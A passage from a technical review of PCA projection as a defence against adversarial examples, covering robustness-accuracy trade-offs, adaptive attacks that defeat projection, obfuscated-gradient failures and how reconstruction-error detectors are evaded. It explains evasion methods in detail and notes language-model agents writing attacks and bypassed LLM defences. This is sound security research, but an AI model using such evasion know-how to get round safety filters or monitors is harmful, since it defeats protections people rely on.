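The trade-off was worse on the activity data. Projecting onto 200 components hardly changed accuracy, but projecting onto 70 reduced it from 96.67% to 94.37%, so the classifier made about 70% more mistakes. With 70 components, a white-box attacker aiming for 90% success needed a perturbation only 1.4 times as large.

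On MNIST the robustness of the linear model stopped improving somewhere between 80 and 60 components. At first, removing components shortens the weight vector far more than it reduces the margin, but eventually the weights that remain are of similar size. Suppose k components are left, each with weight a and each adding c to the margin. The distance to the boundary, which is the margin divided by the length of the weight vector, is then

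kc / (a√k) = (c/a)√k,

which shrinks as k falls. Halving the number of components would make the classifier about 30% easier to attack. Real components are not this uniform, but at some point the loss of margin cancels the benefit of smaller weights, while each further component removed still takes some evidence with it.

Retained variance is therefore a poor guide to choosing k, the number of components to keep. Keeping the 331 components that hold 99% of the variance in MNIST gave the linear model little protection. Even an attacker unaware of the defence succeeded 56.7% of the time with perturbations of size 1.0, compared with 5.9% when only 100 components were kept.

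Choosing k by testing only unaware attacks would also be a mistake. Their success rate fell to 1.4% at k = 10, which makes very aggressive projection look attractive, but reducing k below about 60 gained essentially nothing against white-box attacks. A defender would do better to plot clean accuracy against the average size of the smallest successful white-box perturbation and look for the bend in the curve, which will be in a different place for each dataset and classifier.

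### Sparse components

Steunou and colleagues tested whether sparse PCA, in which each component uses only a few pixels, gives a better trade-off between robustness and accuracy than ordinary PCA. They used MNIST and the task of telling aeroplanes from frogs in greyscale CIFAR-10 images. For each task, they trained a small network with hidden layers of 256 and 128 neurons on 100 to 200 ordinary or sparse components.

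The experiments used four attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel by the same amount, in whichever direction raises the classifier's error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and keeps the total change within a set limit. The momentum iterative method (MIM) does the same, but also carries part of each step into the next. All three are white-box attacks. The Square Attack needs only the classifier's output probabilities and tries random changes to square patches of the image.

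Sparse components did better than ordinary ones throughout. On MNIST, under FGSM with an L-infinity perturbation of size 0.1, accuracy fell below 80% with ordinary PCA but stayed above 95% with sparse PCA. At size 0.2, accuracy was around 70% with sparse PCA and close to random guessing with ordinary PCA. The gap was wider under PGD and MIM but small under the Square Attack.

Sparse PCA also did better in the L2 tests, but Steunou and colleagues tested no L2 perturbation larger than 0.2. That is a weak test on MNIST, because Bhagoji and colleagues' optimised attack needed a perturbation of about 1 to fool an undefended network on most images. The L-infinity results are more informative, and they are consistent with the robustness certificate for linear classifiers, in which sparse weights help mainly against L-infinity attacks.

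Keeping more components again raised clean accuracy and slightly lowered robustness, though less so with sparse PCA. The experiments show that sparse PCA beats ordinary PCA in a small network. But every network in the comparison used some form of projection, and the experiments don't show whether either method beats no projection or a convolutional network.

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) attacked two undefended convolutional networks on MNIST using ten steps of PGD, also with an L-infinity size of 0.1. The smaller network kept 60% accuracy and the larger one 86%. Adversarial training raised these figures to 97% and 98%. In Steunou and colleagues' experiment, ordinary PCA did worse than the larger undefended network, even though they used FGSM, a weaker, single-step attack. The training setups differ, so small gaps mean little, but ordinary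 PCA does not look competitive here. Sparse PCA might be competitive if its advantage holds up in a direct comparison.

### Whether robustness has to cost accuracy

All these defenders gave up some accuracy for robustness, and researchers have argued since 2018 about whether the loss is avoidable. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a problem in which the loss is unavoidable.

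Each input in the example has the label +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time. Many weak features each equal a small multiple of the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. With 10,000 weak features and a multiple of 0.03, any single weak feature is almost useless, but the sign of their average matches the label more than 99% of the time.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06 cannot disguise the strong feature, but can shift the mean of each weak one from 0.03 to −0.03, or the reverse. The attacked input then looks like an ordinary input from the other class whose strong feature is wrong. A very accurate classifier relies on the weak features when the strong one conflicts with them, so it gives the wrong answer. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with error rate δ on clean inputs has an accuracy of at most 19δ under attack,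 which is 19% for a classifier with 99% clean accuracy. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% with or without the attack.

In this example, PCA would wrongly favour the weak features over the strong one. The weak features are all positively correlated with the label, so they vary together, and the first principal component, with a variance of about 10.7, is mostly their average. The strong feature lies mostly along the component with the lowest variance, about 0.25, which a defender would discard first.

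The components PCA keeps look much better under an L2 limit, because changing 10,000 features by 0.06 each takes a perturbation of length 6, while flipping the strong feature from 1 to −1 takes one of length 2.

Tsipras and colleagues also ran an experiment on MNIST in which choosing features resembles choosing k. They trained an ordinary linear classifier using only features that correlated fairly well with the label, and it was robust without adversarial training. Adding more weakly correlated features raised its accuracy and lowered its robustness. Unlike PCA, their method uses the labels to decide which features to keep.

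Yang and colleagues replied that real image classes do not overlap as the classes in this example do. They measured the L-infinity distance between each training image and the nearest one from another class. The smallest distance was 0.737 on MNIST and 0.212 on CIFAR-10, each about seven times the usual attack size.

If all classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the class with the nearest member is perfectly accurate and robust to perturbations smaller than r. Such a perturbation leaves the input less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the assigned class stays the same. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy comes from training methods, not from the data.

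This proves that a good classifier exists but not that anyone can train it, because the classifier in the proof needs the distance to every possible image of each class, including images nobody has collected. Projection can also undermine the argument, because it never increases the distance between two inputs and may reduce it to zero, as it did in the four-point example when it moved a harmful and a harmless input to the same point.

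Yang and colleagues' experiments support part of their case. On MNIST, a variant of adversarial training called TRADES raised the larger network's accuracy under attack from 86.0% to 98.5%, while its clean accuracy stayed at about 99.5%. On CIFAR-10, ordinary adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from zero to 43.5% but cut clean accuracy from 93.8% to 83.5%. The same network classified 99.8% of its clean training images correctly, so its lower clean accuracy came from generalising poorly to new images.

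Too little training data could explain such a failure. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) describes a problem in which the best classifier is both accurate and robust, but adversarial training needs more examples than ordinary training to become accurate. More data would not help in Tsipras and colleagues' example, because no classifier there is both accurate and robust.

In practice, robust image classifiers are still less accurate on clean images than undefended ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared published robust models with undefended networks of the same or a similar design. The average loss of clean accuracy was 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 for L-infinity attacks and 3.5 for L2 attacks of size 0.5. It was 8.5 points on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. About half the comparisons use a similar design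 because nobody had published the accuracy of the exact one. When only exact matches are counted, the loss on CIFAR-100 is 14 points. The newest models in the comparison date from 2024.

Newer training methods reduce the loss of clean accuracy only a little. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) found in *Robust Alignment* that some of this loss is unnecessary. Adversarial training normally uses full-sized perturbations on every image. Using smaller ones on images that the network barely classifies correctly improved clean accuracy and hardly affected robustness. In a comparison with 11 earlier methods on CIFAR-10, their best network reached 82.8% accuracy on clean images and 51.7% under attack, against 82.3% and 50.8% for the strongest earlier method. Another method in the comparison had 85.5% clean accuracy but only 37.2% under attack.

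Recent theory suggests that the tradeoff between robustness and accuracy depends on how flexible the classifier is. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) studies two-class problems in which the classifier can have any decision boundary. It proves that, under mild conditions on the data, the best boundary under attacks of size ε is close to the best one for clean inputs. The gap is at most proportional to ε if the clean boundary is smooth and to √ε if it has corners, so the tradeoff disappears as the attacks get smaller.

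The guarantee concerns the boundary's position, and even a small shift can cause many mistakes if many inputs lie near the boundary. With finite data, the proof also requires a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, which is infeasible for images.

Less flexible classifiers can do worse. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies a simplified version of the networks behind language models. In some of its problems, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy even with unlimited data.

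Projection removes some of the flexibility that Morris and colleagues rely on. A projected classifier gives the same output for inputs that differ only along a discarded direction, however powerful its network is. If the best boundary for clean inputs depends on that direction, the classifier cannot reproduce it and loses accuracy, however small the attacks are.

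## How attackers who know about the projection defeat it

An attacker who knew about the defence succeeded against Bhagoji and colleagues' projected linear model ten times as often as one who did not. Defenders should plan for attackers who know about the projection, since anyone determined to get past a filter will try to find out how it works.

The standard test is therefore an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) set strict conditions for it in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. The attacker starts only after the defender has settled every detail, and is limited only by the threat model, a statement of what the attacker can know and do. A defender who changes a setting to block the attack has built a new defence, which needs a new adaptive attack. Slowing the search, so that finding an adversarial example takes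 ten seconds instead of one, does not make the classifier more robust.

One successful attack shows that a defence can fail, but an unsuccessful one may only mean that the attacker did a poor job. Unless there is a proof of robustness, as there is for linear classifiers, a defender can only report that capable people tried hard to break the defence and could not.

### How the gradient passes through a projection

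Let B be the matrix U_kᵀ, which turns an input x into its k coordinates in the retained subspace, and let f be the classifier trained on those coordinates. The defended model computes f(Bx). To attack it, someone needs the gradient of its error with respect to x. Bhagoji and colleagues derive this themselves with the chain rule:

gradient = Bᵀg,

where g is the gradient with respect to the k coordinates, computed at Bx. An attacker who has f can find g in the usual way, and the projection then costs one extra matrix multiplication.

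The columns of Bᵀ are the first k principal components, so Bᵀg is a weighted sum of retained components and lies inside the retained subspace. Suppose the attacker takes a step of length ε along it:

x′ = x + ε · Bᵀg / ‖Bᵀg‖₂.

Because the components are perpendicular and have length 1, BBᵀ is the identity matrix and ‖Bᵀg‖₂ equals ‖g‖₂. Projecting the altered input therefore gives

Bx′ = Bx + ε · g / ‖g‖₂.

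The classifier receives the whole step. The projection removes nothing, because the attacker put nothing into the directions that it discards.

By the same algebra, the smallest successful perturbation in L2 lies inside the retained subspace. Any perturbation δ splits into a part inside that subspace and a part perpendicular to it, and their squared lengths add up to that of δ. The perpendicular part has no effect on f(Bx), so dropping it shortens the perturbation without changing the output. An attacker with an L2 limit can therefore search the retained subspace alone, which has only k dimensions instead of d. Limits on pixel values complicate this slightly, because a weighted sum of components can push a black pixel below zero, and correcting for that may take a somewhat larger perturbation.

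Under an L-infinity limit, the best perturbation usually has a component outside the subspace, because it changes every pixel by the same amount η. The projection discards that component, but this does not hurt the attacker. For small η, the error still rises by about η‖Bᵀg‖₁, the kind of sum that also appears in the robustness certificate.

Attackers who know about the projection can use existing software. Bhagoji and colleagues added the projection, B, to the network as a fixed layer after the input and ran existing attacks on the combined model.

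In the two-component example, the defender keeps z₁ and drops z₂, so B is the row (1, 0), the score is 0.1·z₁ and its gradient is (0.1, 0). An informed attacker moves the harmful input 10 units along the first component, from (10, 0.1) to (0, 0.1), where the score reaches zero. The defence has increased the distance the attacker must move the input from 0.2 to 10, but evasion is still possible.

An attacker who kept using the old gradient, (0.1, 10), would need about 1,000 units of perturbation to reach the boundary, because each unit would move z₁ by only about 0.01. A defender who tested only this attacker would conclude that projection had multiplied the perturbation needed for evasion by 5,000, when the true factor is 50.

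Keeping B secret would probably not help much, because an attacker with similar data can run PCA on it and should find a similar subspace. Neither Bhagoji and colleagues nor Carlini and Wagner tested projection against such an attacker, but Carlini and Wagner measured the effect of keeping an undefended network's parameters secret. On MNIST, an attack built on a substitute network succeeded 98% of the time with an average L2 perturbation of 5.1, compared with about 2.05 for an attacker who had the parameters. Secrecy therefore forced the attacker to make larger changes to the input, but a defender can get that benefit without projection.

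### Projected networks against ordinary ones

Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the projection defence with the defenders' own fully connected network and trained 26 versions, keeping between 9 and 784 components. Their white-box attack was targeted, so it had to make the network output a particular wrong digit, which is harder than causing just any mistake. They compared the versions by the average L2 size of the perturbation the attack needed.

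The version with 25 components was the hardest to fool. Fooling it took a perturbation nearly three times as large as fooling the version with all 784 did. Versions with more than 25 components were at least 97% accurate on clean images, and accuracy dropped in versions with fewer than 25.

So Carlini and Wagner measured a larger gain than the 44% that Bhagoji and colleagues had reported for their optimised attack. The figures are not directly comparable, because Bhagoji and colleagues kept 40 components and counted any wrong answer as a success. But Carlini and Wagner's case against the defence does not depend on projection having had no effect on this network.

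An ordinary convolutional network with no defence was 99.5% accurate and harder to fool than the 25-component version. A defender who gives the classifier only the k coordinates can't use this convolutional network, because it needs an image as input.

That comparison changes both the projection and the architecture. A defender can use it to choose which classifier to deploy, but it can't separate the effect of projection from the weakness of a fully connected network. A convolutional network with projection might beat both classifiers.

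To hold the architecture fixed, Carlini and Wagner trained a convolutional network on the full-length projections, which are still images. Bhagoji and colleagues had described this version but did not adopt it. The network reached 99% accuracy with 25 or more components, but it was no harder to fool than one trained on the original images.

| Network | Projection | Clean accuracy | Perturbation needed |
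|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | None (all 784 components) | At least 97% | Baseline |
| Fully connected | 25 components | About 97% | Nearly 3 times the baseline |
| Convolutional | None | 99.5% | More than the 25-component network |
| Convolutional | Project and map back | 99% with 25 or more components | No more than without projection |

How much projection helps therefore depends on the classifier, and it did not help the one that was most robust without it.

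Retraining may explain why the gain disappeared. Suppose the defender puts a projection P = U_kU_kᵀ in front of a trained network f without retraining it. An attack on f(Px) is then an attack on f that starts from Px and has to stay inside the retained subspace. Because the attacker has fewer directions to choose from, the shortest successful perturbation is at least as long as the shortest one for f at Px. Retraining removes this guarantee, because the new network learns to classify from the retained components and may become more sensitive along them than f was. Carlini and Wagner did not measure this sensitivity, so the explanation is a guess.

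This result counts against the premise that small adversarial perturbations lie mostly in low-variance directions. Only the part of a perturbation inside the retained subspace can affect the projected convolutional network, and small perturbations within that subspace still fooled it.

### What the defenders had promised

Bhagoji and colleagues describe their goal as increasing the distance between ordinary inputs and the nearest adversarial examples. They say they are not trying to make adversarial examples hard to compute, and that an attack which finds one further away does not count against the defence. They also ran white-box attacks on their own defence, which very few people proposing a defence did in 2017.

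Bhagoji and colleagues make a reasonable kind of claim, and it is true for the models they tested. It has the same form as one of Athalye and colleagues' examples of a specific, testable claim, which is that a defence doubles the average distortion an attacker needs compared with a clearly defined baseline.

The two teams agree on most of the facts. White-box attacks succeed against projected classifiers. Projection forces attackers to use larger perturbations against small fully connected networks, but it helps convolutional networks only a little (according to Bhagoji and colleagues) or not at all (according to Carlini and Wagner). The teams use different baselines. Bhagoji and colleagues compare each model with the same model without projection, and recommend projection as a general addition to other defences. Carlini and Wagner compare it with the best undefended classifier available,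 and conclude that confining attackers to the first principal components is not an effective defence.

For images, Carlini and Wagner have the better baseline, because a defender can use a convolutional network instead of a fully connected one. Their argument is weaker for data with no spatial layout, where convolution has no obvious advantage. They tested projection only on MNIST, so Bhagoji and colleagues' result on smartphone measurements still stands, though the gain was modest.

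### Defences that only hide the gradient

A defence can also look strong because the attack on it has malfunctioned. Most strong attacks follow the gradient, so they fail if the gradient is missing or misleading, even when adversarial examples are close by. Athalye and colleagues call this effect obfuscated gradients and describe three causes:

- Shattered gradients come from operations with no useful derivative, such as rounding.
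- Stochastic gradients come from random changes to the input or the network, which make each gradient a poor guide to the next run.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long chains of computation, in which the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that were said to withstand white-box attackers but had no certified guarantee of robustness. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The researchers' new attacks defeated six of those seven completely and the other partially.

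One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers knew that ordinary gradient attacks could not handle this, so they wrote their own attack. The classifier kept 50% accuracy against it on CIFAR-10, with L-infinity perturbations of up to 0.031. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to zero by running the real encoding when computing the classifier's answer but substituting a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.

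For random defences, attackers averaged the gradient over many random draws. One such defence resized and padded each image at random before classifying it. The strongest attack its designers tried reduced accuracy on ImageNet to 32.8%, and the averaged-gradient attack reduced it to 0%.

Two of the other defences resemble PCA projection but replace the flat retained subspace with a curved surface learned by a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic images. PixelDefend moves each input to a nearby image that has a higher probability under its model, then classifies that image. Its designers reported 46% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and thought it impractical to compute a gradient through the whole process. Athalye and colleagues computed the gradient as if PixelDefend returned its input unchanged, which is nearly true, and cut accuracy to 9%.

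Defense-GAN replaces each input with the closest image it can find among those its generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among these images. A perfect projection would leave them unchanged, just as PCA projection leaves a perturbation inside the retained subspace unchanged. Defense-GAN's search was imprecise and missed them, which partly explains why the defence held up as well as it did. The team therefore needed a different attack, which worked 45% of the time on MNIST.

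PCA projection does not itself obfuscate gradients, because it is a single fixed matrix multiplication with an exact gradient. Any obfuscation would have to come from the network behind it. Bhagoji and colleagues' results also lack the usual signs of obfuscation. When a defence obfuscates gradients, one-step attacks often beat iterative ones, and attackers without access to the model often beat attackers who have it. In their tests, the optimised attack beat the one-step attack, and the attacker who knew about the projection beat the one who didn't.

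Passing such checks proves little by itself. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) warns that researchers had begun to treat a list of five warning signs as a sufficient test, although the list misses some cases. The better reason to trust the measurements for projection is that the gradient is exact. Projection's gain in distance is limited, but it is not the result of a broken attack.

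### Adaptive tests that fell short

Researchers responded to these failures by testing their own defences more rigorously. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, report that the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They selected thirteen defences from three leading conferences to cover a wide range of ideas, and circumvented all of them.

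The designers' own attacks failed mostly because of poor method. Some designers reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others maximised a quantity that did not track whether the attack succeeded, so even a perfect search could have ended with an input the classifier still classified correctly. The successful attacks needed no new techniques and were consistently simpler than the ones the designers had tried. Tramèr and colleagues advise attacking the whole defence at once, including any step that processes the input before the classifier.

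One of the thirteen defences was tested without that step. It describes each image as a sum of wave patterns, keeps only the k strongest, rebuilds the image from them and classifies the result. This is much like projecting onto k principal components, except that the patterns are fixed in advance instead of coming from the data. The designers meant it to stop attacks that change a few pixels by any amount. They built adversarial examples against the undefended classifier, passed them through the filter, and found that most no longer worked. On MNIST, they claimed over 75% accuracy against attackers who could change 55 pixels.

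That claim should have looked suspicious, since changing 25 pixels can make people read a digit differently. Tramèr and colleagues treated the filter as part of the classifier and attacked the two together. Half of their successful attacks changed fewer than about 15 pixels, the same as for an undefended network, so the filter had stopped only attackers who did not know about it.

Combining adversarial training with other defences has a poor record, which bears on Bhagoji and colleagues' suggestion that defenders combine it with projection. Under Athalye and colleagues' attack, thermometer encoding with adversarial training kept 30% accuracy, compared with 47% for adversarial training alone. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network made it no more robust. Tramèr and colleagues saw the same pattern repeatedly, and attribute it to weak attacks during training, which leave the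 classifier unprepared for stronger ones. None of these experiments used PCA projection, but Rao and colleagues found that adding a PCA layer to adversarially trained networks also lowered their accuracy under attack.

### Testing a defence today

Carlini and Wagner's 2017 paper ended with advice that still covers most of what a defender needs to do: defenders should evaluate with strong iterative attacks, include a white-box attacker, test on datasets besides MNIST, and release their code. Those proposing a detector should also report how many attacks it catches at a false positive rate of 1%. Most of the papers Carlini and Wagner examined followed none of this advice, and seven of the ten defences had no public code.

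Much of the evidence on projection comes from MNIST, so it may not carry over to other datasets. Carlini and Wagner found that most defences that made attacks harder on MNIST helped much less on CIFAR-10, and one of the best on MNIST was useless on CIFAR-10.

These standards are easy to apply to a projection defence. The defender makes B a layer of the model, runs an iterative attack on the whole model, and raises the permitted perturbation until the attack always succeeds. If it never does, the attack is faulty. The defender then compares the defended model with the same architecture without projection, to isolate what the projection contributes, and with the best undefended architecture that suits the data, to see whether the projection is worth having.

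Better tools now exist for choosing the attack. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes AttackBench, a standard procedure for comparing attack programs by how well they expose a model's worst-case weaknesses, with results on a public leaderboard. The paper argues that many published attacks were tested inconsistently or with flawed methods, which casts doubt on any robustness figure that depends on them.

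AI systems can also write some of these adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that nobody could automate them, because each defence needs its own attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could break image defences unaided. Each model received a description of the defence and its code, and had to write a program that produced adversarial examples. The strongest group of agents broke 87% of the defences that researchers had rewritten as teaching exercises and 37% of those in their original, messier code. Agents can probably do better now. A PCA projection would be among the easier targets, because its gradient can be written in one line.

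Defences have repeatedly failed such tests. Carlini and colleagues count over thirty published defences against adversarial examples that later analysis showed to be ineffective, and *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) puts the number at over fifty. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, they bypassed twelve recent defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported near-zero attack success rates.

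Outside checks of defences may also become rarer. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs* points out that attacks on large language models take much more time and computing power than attacks on image classifiers, so fewer independent researchers have the resources to run them. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that companies also update their models without announcing it, which makes results hard to reproduce.

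They consider even the simple problem of small perturbations largely unsolved, and add that attacks on language models have no natural size limit. Projection's one demonstrated benefit is that it forces attackers to make a larger change. Testers cannot judge how much this helps unless they can say how large a change is too large.

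## Detecting attacks by reconstruction error, and how detectors are evaded

The projection defence discards the part of an input that lies outside the retained subspace, but a detector can use that part to identify attacks. The reconstruction error r(x) measures its size, which is small for ordinary inputs. If attacks push inputs along low-variance directions, attacked inputs should have larger errors, and a threshold on r(x) should separate the two groups. Engineers use the same kind of test to find unusual network traffic.

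Researchers have built several attack detectors since 2016 and reported good results, but few of those results hold up against a stronger or better-informed attacker. The detectors are based on the idea that flagging an attacked input should be easier than classifying it correctly, as a robust classifier must. Detection also leaves the classifier unchanged, so the only ordinary inputs it affects are those it wrongly flags.

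### How an attack stays under the threshold

In the earlier two-component example, z₁ has a standard deviation of 10, z₂ has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the classifier's score is 0.1·z₁ + 10·z₂. If the defender keeps this classifier and adds a detector that retains only z₁, the reconstruction error is |z₂|. A threshold of 0.3 is three standard deviations of z₂, so if z₂ is normally distributed, the detector flags about 0.3% of ordinary inputs.

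The harmful input at (10, 0.1) has a score of 2. An attacker who does not know about the detector wants the classifier to be confidently wrong, with a score of −3, and makes the smallest change that achieves this by moving z₂ to −0.4. The reconstruction error rises to 0.4, and the detector flags the input. An attacker who knows about the detector leaves z₂ at 0.1 and moves z₁ to −40 instead. The score is again −3, but the reconstruction error is still 0.1. This value of z₁ is very unusual, at four standard deviations from the average, but the detector does not use z₁.

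An informed attacker who leaves z₂ alone has to move the input by 50 units instead of 0.5 to reach a score of −3. Moving z₂ to −0.3, right at the threshold, and z₁ to 0 gives the same score with a perturbation of about 10. An attacker who only wants to cross the boundary can use the original attack, which ends near (9.998, −0.1). The reconstruction error there is 0.1, the same as before the attack, so the detector misses it even though the attack's designer knew nothing about the detector. To catch it, the defender would have to lower the threshold to about 0.1, which would flag roughly a third of ordinary inputs. Projection does stop this attack, but it does so by discarding the evidence in z₂.

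The same algebra holds in any number of dimensions. Write P for the projection U_kU_kᵀ, so that r(x) is the length of x − Px. If a perturbation δ lies inside the retained subspace, then Pδ = δ, and

(x + δ) − P(x + δ) = x − Px.

If a perturbation δ lies entirely within the principal subspace, it doesn't change the part of the input x outside that subspace, so the reconstruction error r(x) stays the same however large δ is. If δ also has a component of length s outside the subspace, the error rises to at most r(x) + s. A detector that flags errors above a threshold τ therefore misses any perturbation for which s is at most τ − r(x), including every perturbation whose total length is below that limit.

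Adding the detector to a projection defence doesn't help either. The smallest L2 perturbation that fools a projected classifier lies inside the retained subspace, so it doesn't change the reconstruction error and the detector misses it.

### The border pixels of MNIST

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, proposed one of the first detectors based on PCA. They divided each coordinate by its standard deviation, so that every component had the same typical size, and then measured the spread of each image's late coordinates rather than its reconstruction error. They used the coordinates from the 700th onwards on MNIST, and from the 2,500th of 3,072 onwards on CIFAR-10. The division makes the test extremely sensitive to the least variable components, where a tiny change amounts to many standard deviations.

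The detector was evaluated by AUROC, the probability that a random attacked image gets a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 50%. The detector reached 100% against the fast gradient sign method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs. Against an iterative attack, it reached 100% on MNIST and about 92% to 93% on the other two.

Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried to evade their own detector. They added a penalty meant to keep the late coordinates' variance within one standard deviation of its average for clean images. With this penalty, their search found no adversarial examples on MNIST and failed for 92% of the CIFAR-10 images. They concluded that evasion appeared difficult.

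Carlini and Wagner reproduced the signal on MNIST and traced it to pixels near the border, which are almost always black. The last principal components consist mostly of these pixels, and the last 74 together hold less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance. An ordinary attack slightly brightens some border pixels that are black in every real image, which makes the late coordinates extremely large. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's test, every image attacked with the fast gradient sign method was more than 10 billion standard deviations from the average.

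The detector relied on a quirk of how MNIST was assembled. A rule that flags any image with a grey pixel at the edge would pick up much the same signal, and an attacker can evade both by leaving the edge pixels unchanged. On CIFAR-10, where the borders contain ordinary scenery, Carlini and Wagner could not detect a difference between clean and attacked images.

That seems to contradict the high scores that Hendrycks and Gimpel reported on CIFAR-10. The size of the attacks probably explains most of the difference. Hendrycks and Gimpel's fast gradient attack changed all 3,072 values by 10/255, which gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of about 2.2. Carlini and Wagner's attack on an undefended CIFAR-10 network needed an average of only 0.17, about a thirteenth of that. A detector that catches only the larger attacks would do little to stop an attacker. The teams also computed different statistics,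 since Carlini and Wagner averaged the size of each component over many images instead of scoring images one at a time.

Carlini and Wagner also evaded the detector, which its designers had tried and failed to do, by generating MNIST images that differed from the originals only in the first k components. The designers' attempt may have failed because their penalty made the search too brittle. The penalty was a logarithm that is undefined outside the permitted range, and on MNIST a small change to one border pixel is enough to land far outside that range. Restricting the search to the first k components avoids this problem because the coordinates on later components never change.

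### Principal components inside the network

Li and Li (2016), in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, looked for signs of an attack inside the classifier by running PCA on the activations of one layer of an ImageNet network. They used 50,000 ordinary photographs and 4,000 adversarial ones. The adversarial images were indistinguishable from the rest on the first two components, but some of them lay five or ten standard deviations from the average on the last 1,000 to 1,500.

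A detector built on those last components separated the two groups with more than 99% accuracy. Li and Li then abandoned it because they realised that these components contribute almost nothing to the network's answer, so an attacker who knows about the detector can erase the traces there with little effect on the attack. They made this argument, which is the same as the one in the two-component example, before anyone had attacked the detector.

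Li and Li's replacement used simpler statistics from each convolutional layer, such as the average size of the PCA coordinates and the largest and smallest values. A linear support vector machine at each layer classified the image as normal or abnormal. Li and Li hoped these statistics would hinder attackers because gradients cannot easily pass through them. Later attacks on obfuscated gradients showed that this kind of protection is unreliable.

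Carlini and Wagner defeated this cascade of classifiers without an adaptive attack. They trained it on examples from their own attack, then tested it on more examples from the same attack. The first layer's classifier caught 62% of them on MNIST while wrongly flagging 37% of clean images. On CIFAR-10 it caught 56% and wrongly flagged 40%, which is not much better than random guessing. They report that the full cascade wrongly flagged 92% of clean images on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10.

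The figures for the full cascade need some care. Carlini and Wagner describe a cascade that rejects an image if any layer's classifier objects, so false positives pile up from layer to layer. In Li and Li's design an image leaves the cascade as soon as one classifier accepts it as normal, and the system flags it only if every classifier objects. Later layers can then only reduce the number of false positives. They can only reduce the number of attacks caught as well, so with the first layer set as in this test, the cascade could catch at most 62% on MNIST. The detector fails on either reading, at least on these two datasets. (Li and Li had tested it on ImageNet.)

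Another detector that Carlini and Wagner examined measures how closely an image's activations in the last hidden layer resemble those of training images from the class the network assigned. The detector relies on adversarial examples being less typical by this measure, but on CIFAR-10, 80% of them were more typical than the clean images they came from.

### Removing components until the answer changes

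Running PCA on a whole dataset of large photographs takes a lot of computation. *Principal Component Properties of Adversarial Samples* (Jere, Herbig and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by running PCA on one image at a time, treating its rows as the data points. An ImageNet photograph with 224 rows then has 224 components, and the defender needs no other images to compute them.

The detector removes an image's principal components one by one, starting with those of lowest variance, and runs the classifier after each removal. It records the number of components k at which the predicted class changes and a probability p from the classifier at that point. A second classifier uses k and p to decide whether the image is adversarial. The idea is that a class produced by an attack depends on fine detail and should change early, while the class of a real object should persist even when the image is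 heavily blurred.

Jere and colleagues tested three attacks on three ImageNet networks. When they trained the second classifier on one combination of attack and network and tested it on others, its accuracy averaged 93.36%. All three attacks targeted only the image classifier, so the experiment didn't test an attacker who also tries to fool the detector.

The single accuracy figure also doesn't show the false positive rate. Jere and colleagues used 128 clean images and 100 adversarial ones for each combination, but attacks are much rarer in real traffic. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, and a detector misclassifies 5% of attacks and 5% of ordinary inputs, then about 98% of its alarms are false.

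Gupte, Banburski and Poggio (2022), in *PCA as a defense against some adversaries*, repeated the experiment with a wider range of attacks and called the earlier results "highly optimistic". They also extended the method so that, when the detector flags an image, the defence answers with the class the prediction first changes to, in the hope that it is the true one. The table gives their results for one ImageNet network. Attack sizes are L-infinity limits, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

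| Attack | Size | Detection accuracy | True class recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | Smallest it can find | 99.0% | 100% |
| DeepFool | Smallest it can find | 83.5–84.5% | 41.9–46.8% |
| Projected gradient descent | 0.01 | 79.5% | 55.5% |
| Projected gradient descent | 0.05 | 58.5% | 37.6% |
| Fast gradient sign | 0.03 | 69.5% | 28.1% |
| Fast gradient sign | 0.1 | 64.0% | 11.1% |

The defence works best against the Carlini–Wagner attack, usually considered the strongest, and worst against the crudest attack. Gupte and colleagues suspect this is because the Carlini–Wagner attack stops as soon as it has changed the classifier's answer, which leaves the true class a close second, so almost any disturbance restores it. For this attack, choosing the classifier's second-ranked class recovers the true class 96.4% of the time, without any PCA.

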